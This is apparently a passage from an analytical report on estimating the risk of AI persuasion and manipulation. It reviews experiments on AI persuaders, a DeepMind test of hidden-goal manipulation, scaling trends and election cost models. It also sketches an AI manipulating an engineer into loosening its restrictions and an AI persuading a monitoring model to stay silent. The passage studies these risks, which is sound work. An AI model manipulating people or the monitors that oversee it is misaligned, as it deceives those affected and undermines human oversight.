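The spread matters less for some decisions than its size suggests. Suppose a government used the table's averages as the probability of the $100 trillion catastrophe in the earlier safeguard example, ignoring the differences in period and scope. The $20 billion safeguard was worth buying if that probability exceeded about 1 in 15,000. The averages for four of the five classes are above that threshold, and the asteroid average, about 1 in 18,500, is slightly below it.

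### Weighting the classes

One response to conflicting classes is to average their estimates, with more weight on the classes that seem most relevant. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to newly intelligent species and the next most to other extinction threats, and his overall average is 3.75%. With the same classes and weights, the geometric mean, which very small values pull down much more strongly, is about 0.03%, less than a hundredth as large.

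People may also choose weights to get the answer they want. Flyvbjerg found that promoters of construction projects often deliberately understate costs to win funding, and recommends independent review and penalties for misleading forecasts. An AI developer that wants to release a model has a similar incentive to emphasise harmless past technologies, while a campaigner against the release might emphasise conquistadors. Critics call this exchange of convenient analogies "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that it at least shows which analogy each side needs. In his table, anyone who wants a figure above 5% has to rely heavily on the comparison with species.

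### Adjusting from a starting point

Many forecasters treat a reference class as only the starting point for an estimate. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* uses four reference classes to estimate when AGI will arrive, and readers can then adjust the result using more specific evidence.

This works well if the evidence is strong or the starting points are close together. Suppose two forecasters begin with the highest and lowest averages in the table, 6.7% and 0.005%. They then see evidence that they agree is ten times as likely if AGI will cause extinction as if it won't. Their estimates rise to about 42% and 0.05%, which are still far apart. The second forecaster would need evidence more than 1,300 times as likely under extinction just to reach the first one's starting point.

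Adjustments can also bring back the bias that the outside view is meant to remove. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) recommends making them only on strong evidence that a project differs from past ones. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a more disciplined version, in which the planner makes an intuitive estimate and then moves it towards the class average. A simple formula for this is:

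**estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)**

Here *r* measures how well similar intuitive estimates have predicted outcomes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the class average is 2% and intuition suggests 50%, the adjusted estimate is about 12% when *r* is 0.2 and 31% when *r* is 0.6. Construction planners can calculate *r* by comparing old forecasts with outcomes, but no such record exists for intuitive forecasts about manipulative superintelligences.

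### Matching on mechanism

A more promising approach is to choose cases in which the harm comes about in the same way as the harm being estimated. The class of newly intelligent species is then a poor guide to manipulation, because the harm humans did to species such as mammoths didn't involve persuasion. Freitas-Groff defends the class by arguing that disease, predation and over-harvesting all involve a species using an ecosystem without regard for its neighbours. But that description is so general that it would fit almost any powerful newcomer.

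Choosing reference classes by mechanism works better if the forecaster divides the question into steps. To manipulate an engineer into loosening its restrictions, an AI might first have to gain the engineer's trust, then make a false request seem legitimate, then avoid discovery until the change took effect. Romance fraud is relevant to gaining trust, business email compromise to making the request, and espionage to avoiding discovery. Each involves a similar obstacle, though none resembles a superintelligence on the surface. These cases also suggest defences, such as confirming an unusual request through a separate channel.

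A forecaster still needs a success rate for each step, which means counting failures as well as successes. Some organisations do this by sending their staff fake phishing emails and recording how many respond. Such tests avoid the selection bias of famous cases because the organisation knows everyone it contacted. But they measure brief approaches to ordinary staff, so the forecaster would still have to estimate how much better a far more capable persuader would do over months of contact.

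## Experiments with today's AI persuaders

Experimenters can count every attempt at persuasion, including the failures, most of which histories leave out. Over the past two years, researchers have paid tens of thousands of people to talk to AI systems set up to change their minds. These experiments are the best available evidence on *e*, the effect on each person reached, but they cover only existing systems and mostly conversations of a few minutes.

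### The standard design

Participants read a statement, such as a proposed government policy, and rate how much they agree with it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to chat with an AI that argues for the statement, a human who does the same, or an AI that discusses a neutral topic. Afterwards they rate the statement again. If the people who talked to the persuasive AI now average 62 and those who had the neutral chat average 50, the effect is 12 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, so a large difference at the end can be attributed to the conversations.

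On a 100-point agreement scale, a 12-point shift from 45 to 57 turns disagreement into agreement, but someone who moves from 20 to 32 still disagrees. A 12-point effect therefore doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides. To estimate harm, a forecaster needs to know what share of people will act differently, and most of these experiments don't measure that.

### What makes a model more persuasive

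*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest experiments of this kind. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models, covering 707 political issues in all. They could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes. The leading models shifted participants' views by about 10.6 points. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5.

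To isolate the effect of a model's size, the researchers gave openly available models of many sizes the same conversational training. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pre-training, the first stage of building a model, added 1.83 points. Across all the models tested, the figure was 1.59. Among models that companies had finished training in their own ways, there was no reliable trend, with an estimate of 0.32 points and a 95% interval from −1.2 to 1.9.

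Post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, made more difference than scale. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although the researchers believed both were much larger. In a direct comparison, it beat an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They couldn't see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions.

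They also trained models specifically to persuade. In the more successful method, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points and of commercial models by 0.6. It raised a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no measurable benefit.

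The Llama result affects estimates of *P*, the probability that someone builds and uses a manipulative system, because it shows that people with modest resources can make a small model more persuasive even if the leading companies make their own models less so. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body behind much of this research, restricts access to transcripts partly because people could use them, together with the measured effects, to train AI persuaders.

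Personalisation had little effect, adding 0.43 points on average and no more than 1 point with any method. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included nine facts such as age and political party. This supports the sceptical side of the earlier dispute over tailored arguments, but an assistant could learn much more about someone from years of private messages.

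The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can". Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the basic instruction: recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which relies on listening and shared experience. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

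Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use information. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among those who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

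The false claims don't seem to make these models more persuasive. When the researchers told a version of Llama to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. If so, stopping a model from making false statements would reduce the harm *c* from each changed belief, but might barely reduce the effect *e*.

### Moving voters towards a candidate

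A preference between candidates is usually harder to change than an opinion on a policy. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two main candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or in the 2025 Canadian or Polish elections. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that after about six minutes, the AI that favoured Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

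The shift in support for candidates after talking with an AI looks inconsistent with Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaign contact has an average effect of about zero on Americans' choice of candidate. But both findings can be true, because a Trump supporter who moves from 5 to 9 on a 100-point scale of support for Harris will still vote for Trump. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear whether the effects would occur in real politics. The warning probably made participants more guarded, which makes the result more impressive. But they had also agreed to listen, which most voters who meet a canvasser have not.

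### AI against human experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The top human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the policy issues everyone argued about. The table shows how much each group changed opinions compared with a neutral chat, and the size of the AI's lead.

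| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | The tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

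The AI's effect averaged 13.9 points over the first two experiments. Its lead over the debaters depends on the statistical model. The 4.6-point lead implies an AI effect of about 12.9 points, while an analysis that treats the AI's results in each experiment separately gives a lead of 6.0 points. In both analyses, the AI's estimated effect was at least as large as that of any of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments, the best of whom reached 9.9 points.

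Hackenburg and colleagues also report how many people changed sides, which is closer to what *e* requires. Of the participants who started out opposed to the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims closely tracked the effect on opinions. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods, as whether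 they felt their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

The experiment can't show that the claims alone were responsible, because the limits also made the replies shorter and slower. But when the researchers analysed both together, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. Today's systems therefore seem to persuade people the way a well-prepared debater does, only much faster, rather than by exploiting a special weakness in human psychology.

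This matters for attempts to manipulate a few important people. An AI posing as a colleague in a text chat would arouse suspicion if it sent 300 well-argued words in a second. At a believable speed, it would be about as persuasive as a coached debater, though it could approach hundreds of employees at once. An AI that works openly as someone's assistant can use its full speed.

### Getting people to act

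Opinions do harm only when people act on them, and the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action, donating money. It compared an AI with 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm that had collected for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3% of the bonus, or about 21p, and the canvassers by 6.6%, or about 7p. The AI increased both the share of people who gave and the amount that donors gave.

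In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults to test whether AI could get people to sign real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate page, and the researchers counted only those who finished. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These figures are percentages of people rather than points on an opinion scale, so they could serve directly as values of *e* for a small political act.

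The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the least effective of eight strategies for getting it signed, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan exactly when and how they would act, at 21.2.

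The researchers found no evidence of a correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.18 in the two experiments. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the second coefficient is based on only eight strategies and, by a standard calculation, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. The poor performance of factual information is better evidence that changing minds and prompting action are different tasks.

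This may be because, in exploratory analyses, opinions moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures rose mainly among people who already did. Someone who wanted to cause a riot might only need to get sympathisers to act, without converting opponents. A safety test that measures only opinions would miss this effect on behaviour and might rank models in the wrong order.

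Petitions and small donations are still easy to agree to. An employee who bypasses a security rule risks their job, and none of these experiments tested a request with a comparable risk.

### How quickly the effects fade

One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues collected new opinion ratings from 2,782 participants in the comparison with experts, a median of 10 months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About 4.5 months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

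These results suggest that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts. If 39% of the effect remained after each month, less than 0.01% would be left after ten months, but about a seventh of the AI's effect was. The comparison is rough because the two follow-ups involved different models and issues.

The timing of the harm therefore matters as much as the immediate effect. A conversation the night before an election loses very little of its effect by polling day, and an official persuaded to approve a transfer needs to stay persuaded only until the money has gone. But a slow campaign to change a country's politics would need a lasting effect or repeated contact.

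Nobody knows how much repeated conversations would increase an AI's persuasive effect. As an invented example, suppose an AI raises the same issue every month, each conversation adds 13 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next. The effect just after each conversation would level off at about 22 points. The real effect could be smaller if people grow tired of the subject, or larger if they come to trust the AI.

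### Testing manipulation rather than persuasion

Most of these experiments don't separate manipulation from honest argument. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to study manipulation itself in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements. Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. For others, the researchers gave the model the hidden goal but no such instructions, and told it not to deceive. A third group read information cards that also favoured one side.

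The researchers used another AI to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perceptions. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't.

However, the extra tactics often made no clear difference. On public policy, both versions of the AI changed more beliefs than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly. The manipulative version did better on some measures, such as reversing people's preference between two supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion, while maligning other people correlated with more. These correlations are hard to interpret because the model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

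Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to estimate *e*. But the study doesn't show that manipulation works no better than honest argument, because the version without manipulative instructions also had a hidden goal and sometimes used the same tactics. Results for participants in India also differed significantly from those for participants in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The other large experiments recruited mostly in the UK, so forecasters should be cautious about applying their results elsewhere.

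Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically try to cause serious harm, so they used invented investment funds, supplements and campaign groups, put only small bonuses at stake, and told participants the truth afterwards.

### Why AI persuading AI is weak evidence about people

Testing models on other models avoids this ethical problem and is much cheaper. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's opinion-shift scores come from tests like these. But a simulated person may not behave like a real one. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often than it did with people. They think this was probably because the simulated participants responded differently. If simulated people change how the persuader behaves, the test can mismeasure how often it uses manipulative tactics, as well as how well they work.

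The outcome of a persuasion attempt is even harder to simulate. A language model that says it has changed its mind has no vote to cast or money to lose. It may give in because its developer trained it to be agreeable, or hold firm because its developer trained it to resist certain requests. We can't tell from either response whether a person would have been bored, suspicious or convinced.

Data from real people can make a simulated listener more useful. In the *Levers* experiments, a model trained on tens of thousands of human conversations chose between possible replies, and its choices made open models more persuasive. But it improved commercial models much less, and it could learn only from tactics that earlier models had already tried on people, while a far more capable persuader might use others. Tests of AI on AI are most directly relevant when the target is an AI, such as a system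 that monitors another model and might be persuaded not to raise an alarm.

### Extending the trend

If each tenfold increase in computing power continued to add 1.83 points, doubling the 10.6-point effect of the leading models would take about 5.8 tenfold increases (10.6/1.83). The table shows how much this result depends on the estimated gain. The highest and lowest gains are the ends of the 95% interval for the models that received the same training.

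| Gain per tenfold step | Steps needed to add 10.6 points | Total increase in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 points | 4.7 | About 50,000 times |
| 1.83 points | 5.8 | About 600,000 times |
| 1.59 points (all models) | 6.7 | About 5 million times |
| 1.42 points | 7.5 | About 30 million times |

If developers increased computing power tenfold every two years, doubling the effect at the 1.83-point rate would take nearly 12 years. That slow pace is only limited reassurance, because developers can also make models more persuasive in other ways. The most persuasive combination in the same experiments had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, already halfway to a doubling, without a larger model. The trend also covers only the computing power used in pre-training, so it leaves out the post-training improvements, which mattered more.

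The increase from 10.6 points in those experiments to 13.9 in the comparison with experts also doesn't establish a trend, because the later participants discussed different issues and had longer conversations.

A straight line must eventually fail anyway, because the rating scale stops at 100. If people begin at 50 on average, a system that could convince anyone of anything would raise the average rating by only 50 points, so it would look less than four times as persuasive as the AI that beat the debaters.

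People's capacity to absorb information may impose an earlier limit. When the AI's claims increased from about 12 to 37 per conversation, persuasion rose by about 4 points. Tripling the claims again would mean about 110 in 14 minutes, or one every eight seconds, which few people could read carefully. So if persuasion continues to depend on the number of claims, a short chat may not be able to become much more persuasive. Longer conversations could include more claims, but only with people willing to have them.

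Trends from these experiments cannot predict the effect of a mechanism they did not test. The AI systems could only chat by text with people the researchers assigned to them. A more capable system that acts on its own could plant evidence around a target, like the AI that turned the politician against his aide, or find the most susceptible people by trial and error, as Working America did with voters. A person who had relied on an AI for years might also accept its claims without needing 37 supporting facts.

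### What the experiments leave out

Some features of the experiments probably make the measured effects larger than they would be in ordinary life. The researchers paid people to take part. Outside a survey, it is hard to get people to sustain demanding political conversations, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes this as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion. Bengio and colleagues point out, among other differences from ordinary life, that participants heard from only one side and lost nothing if they were wrongly persuaded.

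Other features of these experiments probably make the measured effects smaller than a real manipulator's would be. Nearly every result comes from a single text conversation with a stranger. The researchers couldn't threaten people, exploit a bereavement or spend a year building a false friendship, all of which fraudsters do. Participants also had the protections of a study. The petition and Google DeepMind experiments, for example, ended with a debriefing, whereas a real manipulator would try to prevent anyone from correcting the victim.

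These biases don't cancel out, because their importance depends on the target. Paying participants for their attention matters most for estimates about millions of voters. For an official who already works with an AI assistant all day, the lack of evidence on long relationships and high-stakes decisions matters more.

An employer could get better evidence of how well an AI can manipulate people by letting it try to talk consenting staff into breaking a rule in a realistic exercise. But staff who know about the exercise will be more alert than usual, and hiding it from them while the AI spends months winning their trust would mean deceiving them throughout.

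## From an effect in an experiment to an effect on society

Researchers who test AI persuaders pay people to take part, so nearly everyone assigned to talk to the AI does so. Outside an experiment, a manipulative AI would first have to get people to listen. If it then changed their opinions, the effect on society would depend on whether those changes altered something larger, such as who wins an election.

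### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divides persuasion into two steps. People first receive a message, meaning they come across it and understand it, and then they accept or reject it. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare quote two axioms from his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. According to the reception axiom, people who are more mentally engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. According to the resistance axiom, people tend to resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.

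Attentive people are easier to reach but harder to convince. In an invented example, a campaign's message reaches 10% of inattentive voters, 50% of moderately attentive ones and 90% of very attentive ones. Of those it reaches, 50%, 25% and 5% accept it, so the campaign persuades 5% of the first group, 12.5% of the second and 4.5% of the third. An experiment that made everyone read the message would find inattentive voters the easiest to persuade, at 50%, although the campaign persuades only 5% of them.

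In the chain P × N × e × c, the receiving step determines *N* and the accepting step determines *e*. Nearly all experiments measure only *e*. A forecaster who multiplies the measured effect by the number of people with an internet connection assumes that all of them receive the message.

In a later paper, Zaller conceded that the model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape, including those of people who vote for their group's interests or according to whether times are good. These voters might accept an argument about a policy and still vote as they always have.

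### What it costs to change a mind

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to account for both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. They measured acceptance in two survey experiments with 10,417 people, then estimated the cost of getting people to receive the message.

In the first experiment, some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he thought illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others chatted with Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to convince them of the same thing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher were about equally persuasive. Chen and colleagues summarise both effects as an increase in support of about 13 percentage points immediately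 and 5 points about a month later. It made no measurable difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or posed as a human, so a law requiring AI systems to identify themselves would not have protected these participants.

The second experiment compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Support for the tuition policy rose by 20.3 points with the chatbot and 19.1 with the advertisement. Opposition to a higher minimum wage rose by 12.5 and 9.7 points, respectively, and support for letting transgender people use the restroom that matches the gender they live as rose by 6.0 and 9.8. Across all three issues, the two methods did not differ significantly in the share of people they won over.

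Chen and colleagues then turned to the cost of reaching people. Political practitioners told them that showing a video advertisement that viewers can't skip on YouTube cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents each. For chatbots, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to:

- They spent $199.74 on Meta's social networks on advertisements inviting people to chat, which led to 55 conversations. Adding 5 cents each for running the model, a conversation cost $3.68.
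- They ran similar advertisements offering a $1 gift card, which led to 102 conversations at $2.64 each.
- They calculated that Prolific, the company that supplied their survey participants, could provide conversations for $2.39 each.

They divided these prices by the long-run effect of 5 points to get the cost of persuading one person. At that effect, one person is persuaded for every 20 conversations, which cost about $48 through Prolific and $53 and $74 through the two Meta campaigns. Video advertisements cost $100 per person persuaded, so chatbots looked cheaper.

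The 5-point figure is uncertain. Chen and colleagues give it as the effect on the tuition question, but their detailed results for that question show 7 points after five weeks. Five points is closer to the average across their three immigration questions. Using 7 points would lower every cost by about 29% and leave the ranking unchanged.

### How the lab-to-field discount decides the ranking

Dividing 5 cents by 5% gives $1, not $100. The rest of the difference comes from the lab-to-field discount, the fraction of an experimental effect expected to remain in ordinary life. Participants in the experiments had to watch the advertisements and were told to pay attention, whereas YouTube viewers can look away until their video begins. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) add that academics often test advertisements outside a real campaign, which makes the tests less realistic.

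Chen and colleagues asked 17 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect would remain on YouTube, and 12 replied. Their median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Applied to the 5-point effect, this range gives a cost of $1.70 to $100 per persuaded person. Chen and colleagues used 1%, the lowest answer. For chatbots they used 100%, assuming that a conversation with someone who clicked on an advertisement works as well as one in the experiment.

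The table shows what happens if 14% of the effect survives in every case. The values in the last column are calculated from Chen and colleagues' figures, and they do not report them.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Discount they used | Their cost per persuaded person | Cost if 14% survives for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 1% | $100 | $7 |
| Chat, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 100% | $74 | $526 |
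| Chat, $1 gift card, through Meta | $2.64 | 100% | $53 | $377 |
| Chat through Prolific | $2.39 | 100% | $48 | $341 |

The ranking reverses, and the advertisements become about 50 to 70 times cheaper than the chatbots. The ratio is the same for any discount that applies equally to both, because the two had similar effects in the experiments and a conversation costs about 50 to 70 times as much as a view. If chatbots keep their full effect, they are cheaper only when the advertisements keep less than about 2% of theirs. At Google's own figures of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, the advertisements would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded person even if they kept only 1% of their effect.

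Chen and colleagues say they chose 1% because persuasion in real campaigns often has minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate how persuasive messages are. They call the choice conservative and describe the calculation as a bounding exercise. That makes sense if the purpose is to avoid underestimating chatbots, because discounting the advertisements harshly and the chatbots not at all makes the chatbots look as threatening as possible. They still conclude that chatbots are not yet a substantially greater threat than existing methods, and equal discounts would strengthen that conclusion. But it's misleading to quote the $48 to $74 and the $100 side by side as though they were best estimates of the same quantity.

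A 14% discount for chatbots isn't a best estimate either, because the experts answered a question about YouTube. People who choose to chat are already attentive, so inattention, one of the main reasons for discounting an advertisement, doesn't apply. The case for no discount is strongest for Prolific, where a campaign would pay the same kind of people to do the same thing as in the experiment. It is much weaker for Meta. In 59% of the conversations from the gift-card campaign, the user never replied to the chatbot's greeting. In 29 of the 102 conversations that Chen and colleagues counted, the user wrote only one message, while participants in the experiments typically wrote four. Counting only conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages would raise the cost from $53 to about $73 before any discount.

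The published version doesn't seem to have changed the comparison. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the paper appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* with estimates of $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots from four companies raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 points, against 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. They conclude that the latest models have overtaken campaign advertising. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also achieved 20.3 points on the same question in the earlier study, where the same 43-second video advertisement scored 19.1. The chatbots' lead therefore appeared because the advertisement did worse with a new sample, not because the chatbots did better.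 On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect similarly rose only from 12.5 to 13.6 points. Even if the lead is real, a chatbot that is 50% more persuasive than an advertisement doesn't make up for a conversation costing 50 times as much as a view.

### How many people would talk to a campaign's chatbot

A campaign is limited by cost, and it may also run out of people willing to chat. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States. Persuading 5% of them would change the minds of 5,500 people, too few to matter in most national elections.

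Meta reaches far more people, but few of them respond. Of the 8,253 users who saw the gift-card advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) had a conversation in which they wrote at least twice. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults, roughly half the total, would lead to 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 persuaded people. They suggest this estimate is probably an upper bound, because people respond more readily to a university than to other organisations.

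They contrast this with YouTube, where a month of advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. That total again depends on the 1% discount, and at 14% it would be 294,000. If the 1% discount also applied to Meta, the Meta total would fall to about 8,000.

A better estimate would need a trial outside a survey. A campaign could randomly choose which voters to approach with a chatbot, then compare everyone it approached, including the great majority who ignored the invitation, with everyone it didn't. The difference would reflect both reception and acceptance, so nobody would have to guess how much to discount a survey result. Such a trial may already be possible, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations are using AI to hold text conversations with the public.

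### From changed votes to a changed winner

Chen and colleagues describe their results as costs per vote, but they measured support for policies. Counting each persuaded person as a vote probably overstates the effect on votes, because campaign contact has a near-zero average effect on choice of candidate. Even if a manipulator can change votes, the harm depends on whether it changes the winner, and a simple model shows how likely that is.

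Before an election, nobody knows exactly what the margin between two candidates will be. Suppose that forecasters expect a tie and that their uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that about two-thirds of possible results lie within 5 points of a tie. Each candidate then has a 50% chance. If a manipulator shifts the margin by *s* points towards one of them, that candidate's chance of winning becomes:

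**P(win) = Φ((m + s)/5)**

Here *m* is the expected margin without manipulation, which is zero in a tied race, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For a 1-point shift, Φ(0.2) is 57.9%, so the manipulator raises the candidate's chance of winning from 50% by about 8 percentage points.

| Shift in the margin | Chance of winning a tied race | Chance of winning when 10 points behind |
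|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 points | 50.8% | 2.4% |
| 1 point | 57.9% | 3.6% |
| 5 points | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 10 points | 97.7% | 50.0% |

The same 1-point shift raises a candidate's chance of winning about six times as much in a tied race as in one where the candidate is 10 points behind. In 100 tied races, a 1-point shift in each would win about eight more for the favoured side. A manipulator would therefore concentrate on close races, so an estimate based on the average race would be too low.

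In a country with 10 million voters, 50,000 people would have to switch sides to shift the margin by 1 point. If every voter saw the invitation and responded at the rate Chen and colleagues found on Meta, about 88,000 would have a conversation. Assuming the full 5-point effect, about 4,400 of them would switch, which would move the margin by less than 0.1 points and raise the chance of winning by about 0.7 percentage points.

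We can also use the model to test the discounts. If video advertisements changed one vote for every $7 spent, a campaign could buy 50,000 switches for about $360,000 and raise its chance of winning by 8 percentage points. Several million dollars would then make a candidate in a tied race almost certain to win, unless the opponent did the same. This is hard to reconcile with the trials that found no average effect on people's choice of candidate. So 14% may be reasonable for what the experts estimated, opinions about a policy the day after a video, but it is probably much too high for votes. This supports Chen and colleagues' pessimism about advertisements, and is an equally good reason to be pessimistic about chatbots.

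A successful manipulator might also be impossible to detect from the result alone. If forecasting errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, an unexpected 1-point shift looks like ordinary error. Investigators would need evidence from the conversations.

To convert a change in a candidate's chance of winning into expected harm, a forecaster must also estimate how much worse one winner would be than the other. In a tied race between two similar candidates, an 8-point change in that chance does little direct damage, but it could do enormous damage if one candidate intended to start a war. The estimate of *c* therefore depends mostly on politics and hardly at all on the AI.

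### When both sides have an AI

The election model contains one manipulator and no opponent, while real campaigns respond to each other. In the two-step model of *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991), citizens receive two opposing flows of communication, so the result depends on the difference between the two sides.

Suppose both campaigns can reach 40% of voters with an AI. One side's system wins over 3% of the people it reaches, and the other's wins over 2%. The side with the more persuasive system gains 1.2% of voters and loses 0.8%, for a net gain of 0.4%. This moves the margin by 0.8 points and raises that side's chance of winning a tied race by about 6 percentage points. If both systems were equally persuasive, the net effect would be zero, however many people each had won over. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such contests could come to depend on who has access to the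 most powerful AI, rather than who has the better case or the more talented advocates.

A superintelligence available to only one side would therefore be more dangerous than the same system available to everyone, at least in elections. A short head start might be enough to decide the result, because an opponent who gets an equivalent system a week after polling day can't undo it.

A campaign can still change society when it leaves the margin unchanged. Zaller's theory, as described in *The RAS Model*, a test of the theory, predicts that opinion will polarise along party lines in an intense campaign where two opposing messages are about equally visible. The effect should be strongest among the people who follow politics most closely. Two evenly matched AI systems could therefore cancel out in the vote count while making each side more hostile to the other, and a forecaster who looked only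 at election results would miss that harm.

Competition offers less protection to a single official. Rivals can see and answer a television advertisement, but nobody outside a private conversation knows that there is anything to answer.

### Chatbots that people already use

The largest expense in Chen and colleagues' estimate is getting people to start a conversation, an expense that companies running popular chatbots don't have. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, reports in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that roughly 25% of American adults use chatbots daily. That is about 65 million people, compared with the 1.1 million conversations that an advertising campaign on Meta might produce.

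Without recruitment, the only remaining cost is the 5 cents for running the model, and even that is not an extra cost if the user would have had the conversation anyway. One view of a YouTube advertisement also costs 5 cents, so if the effects and discounts were equal, a chatbot that people already use would cost no more per persuaded person than video advertising. If it argued for a policy once with each of 65 million users, it would change about 455,000 minds if 14% of the 5-point effect survived, and 3.25 million if all of it did.

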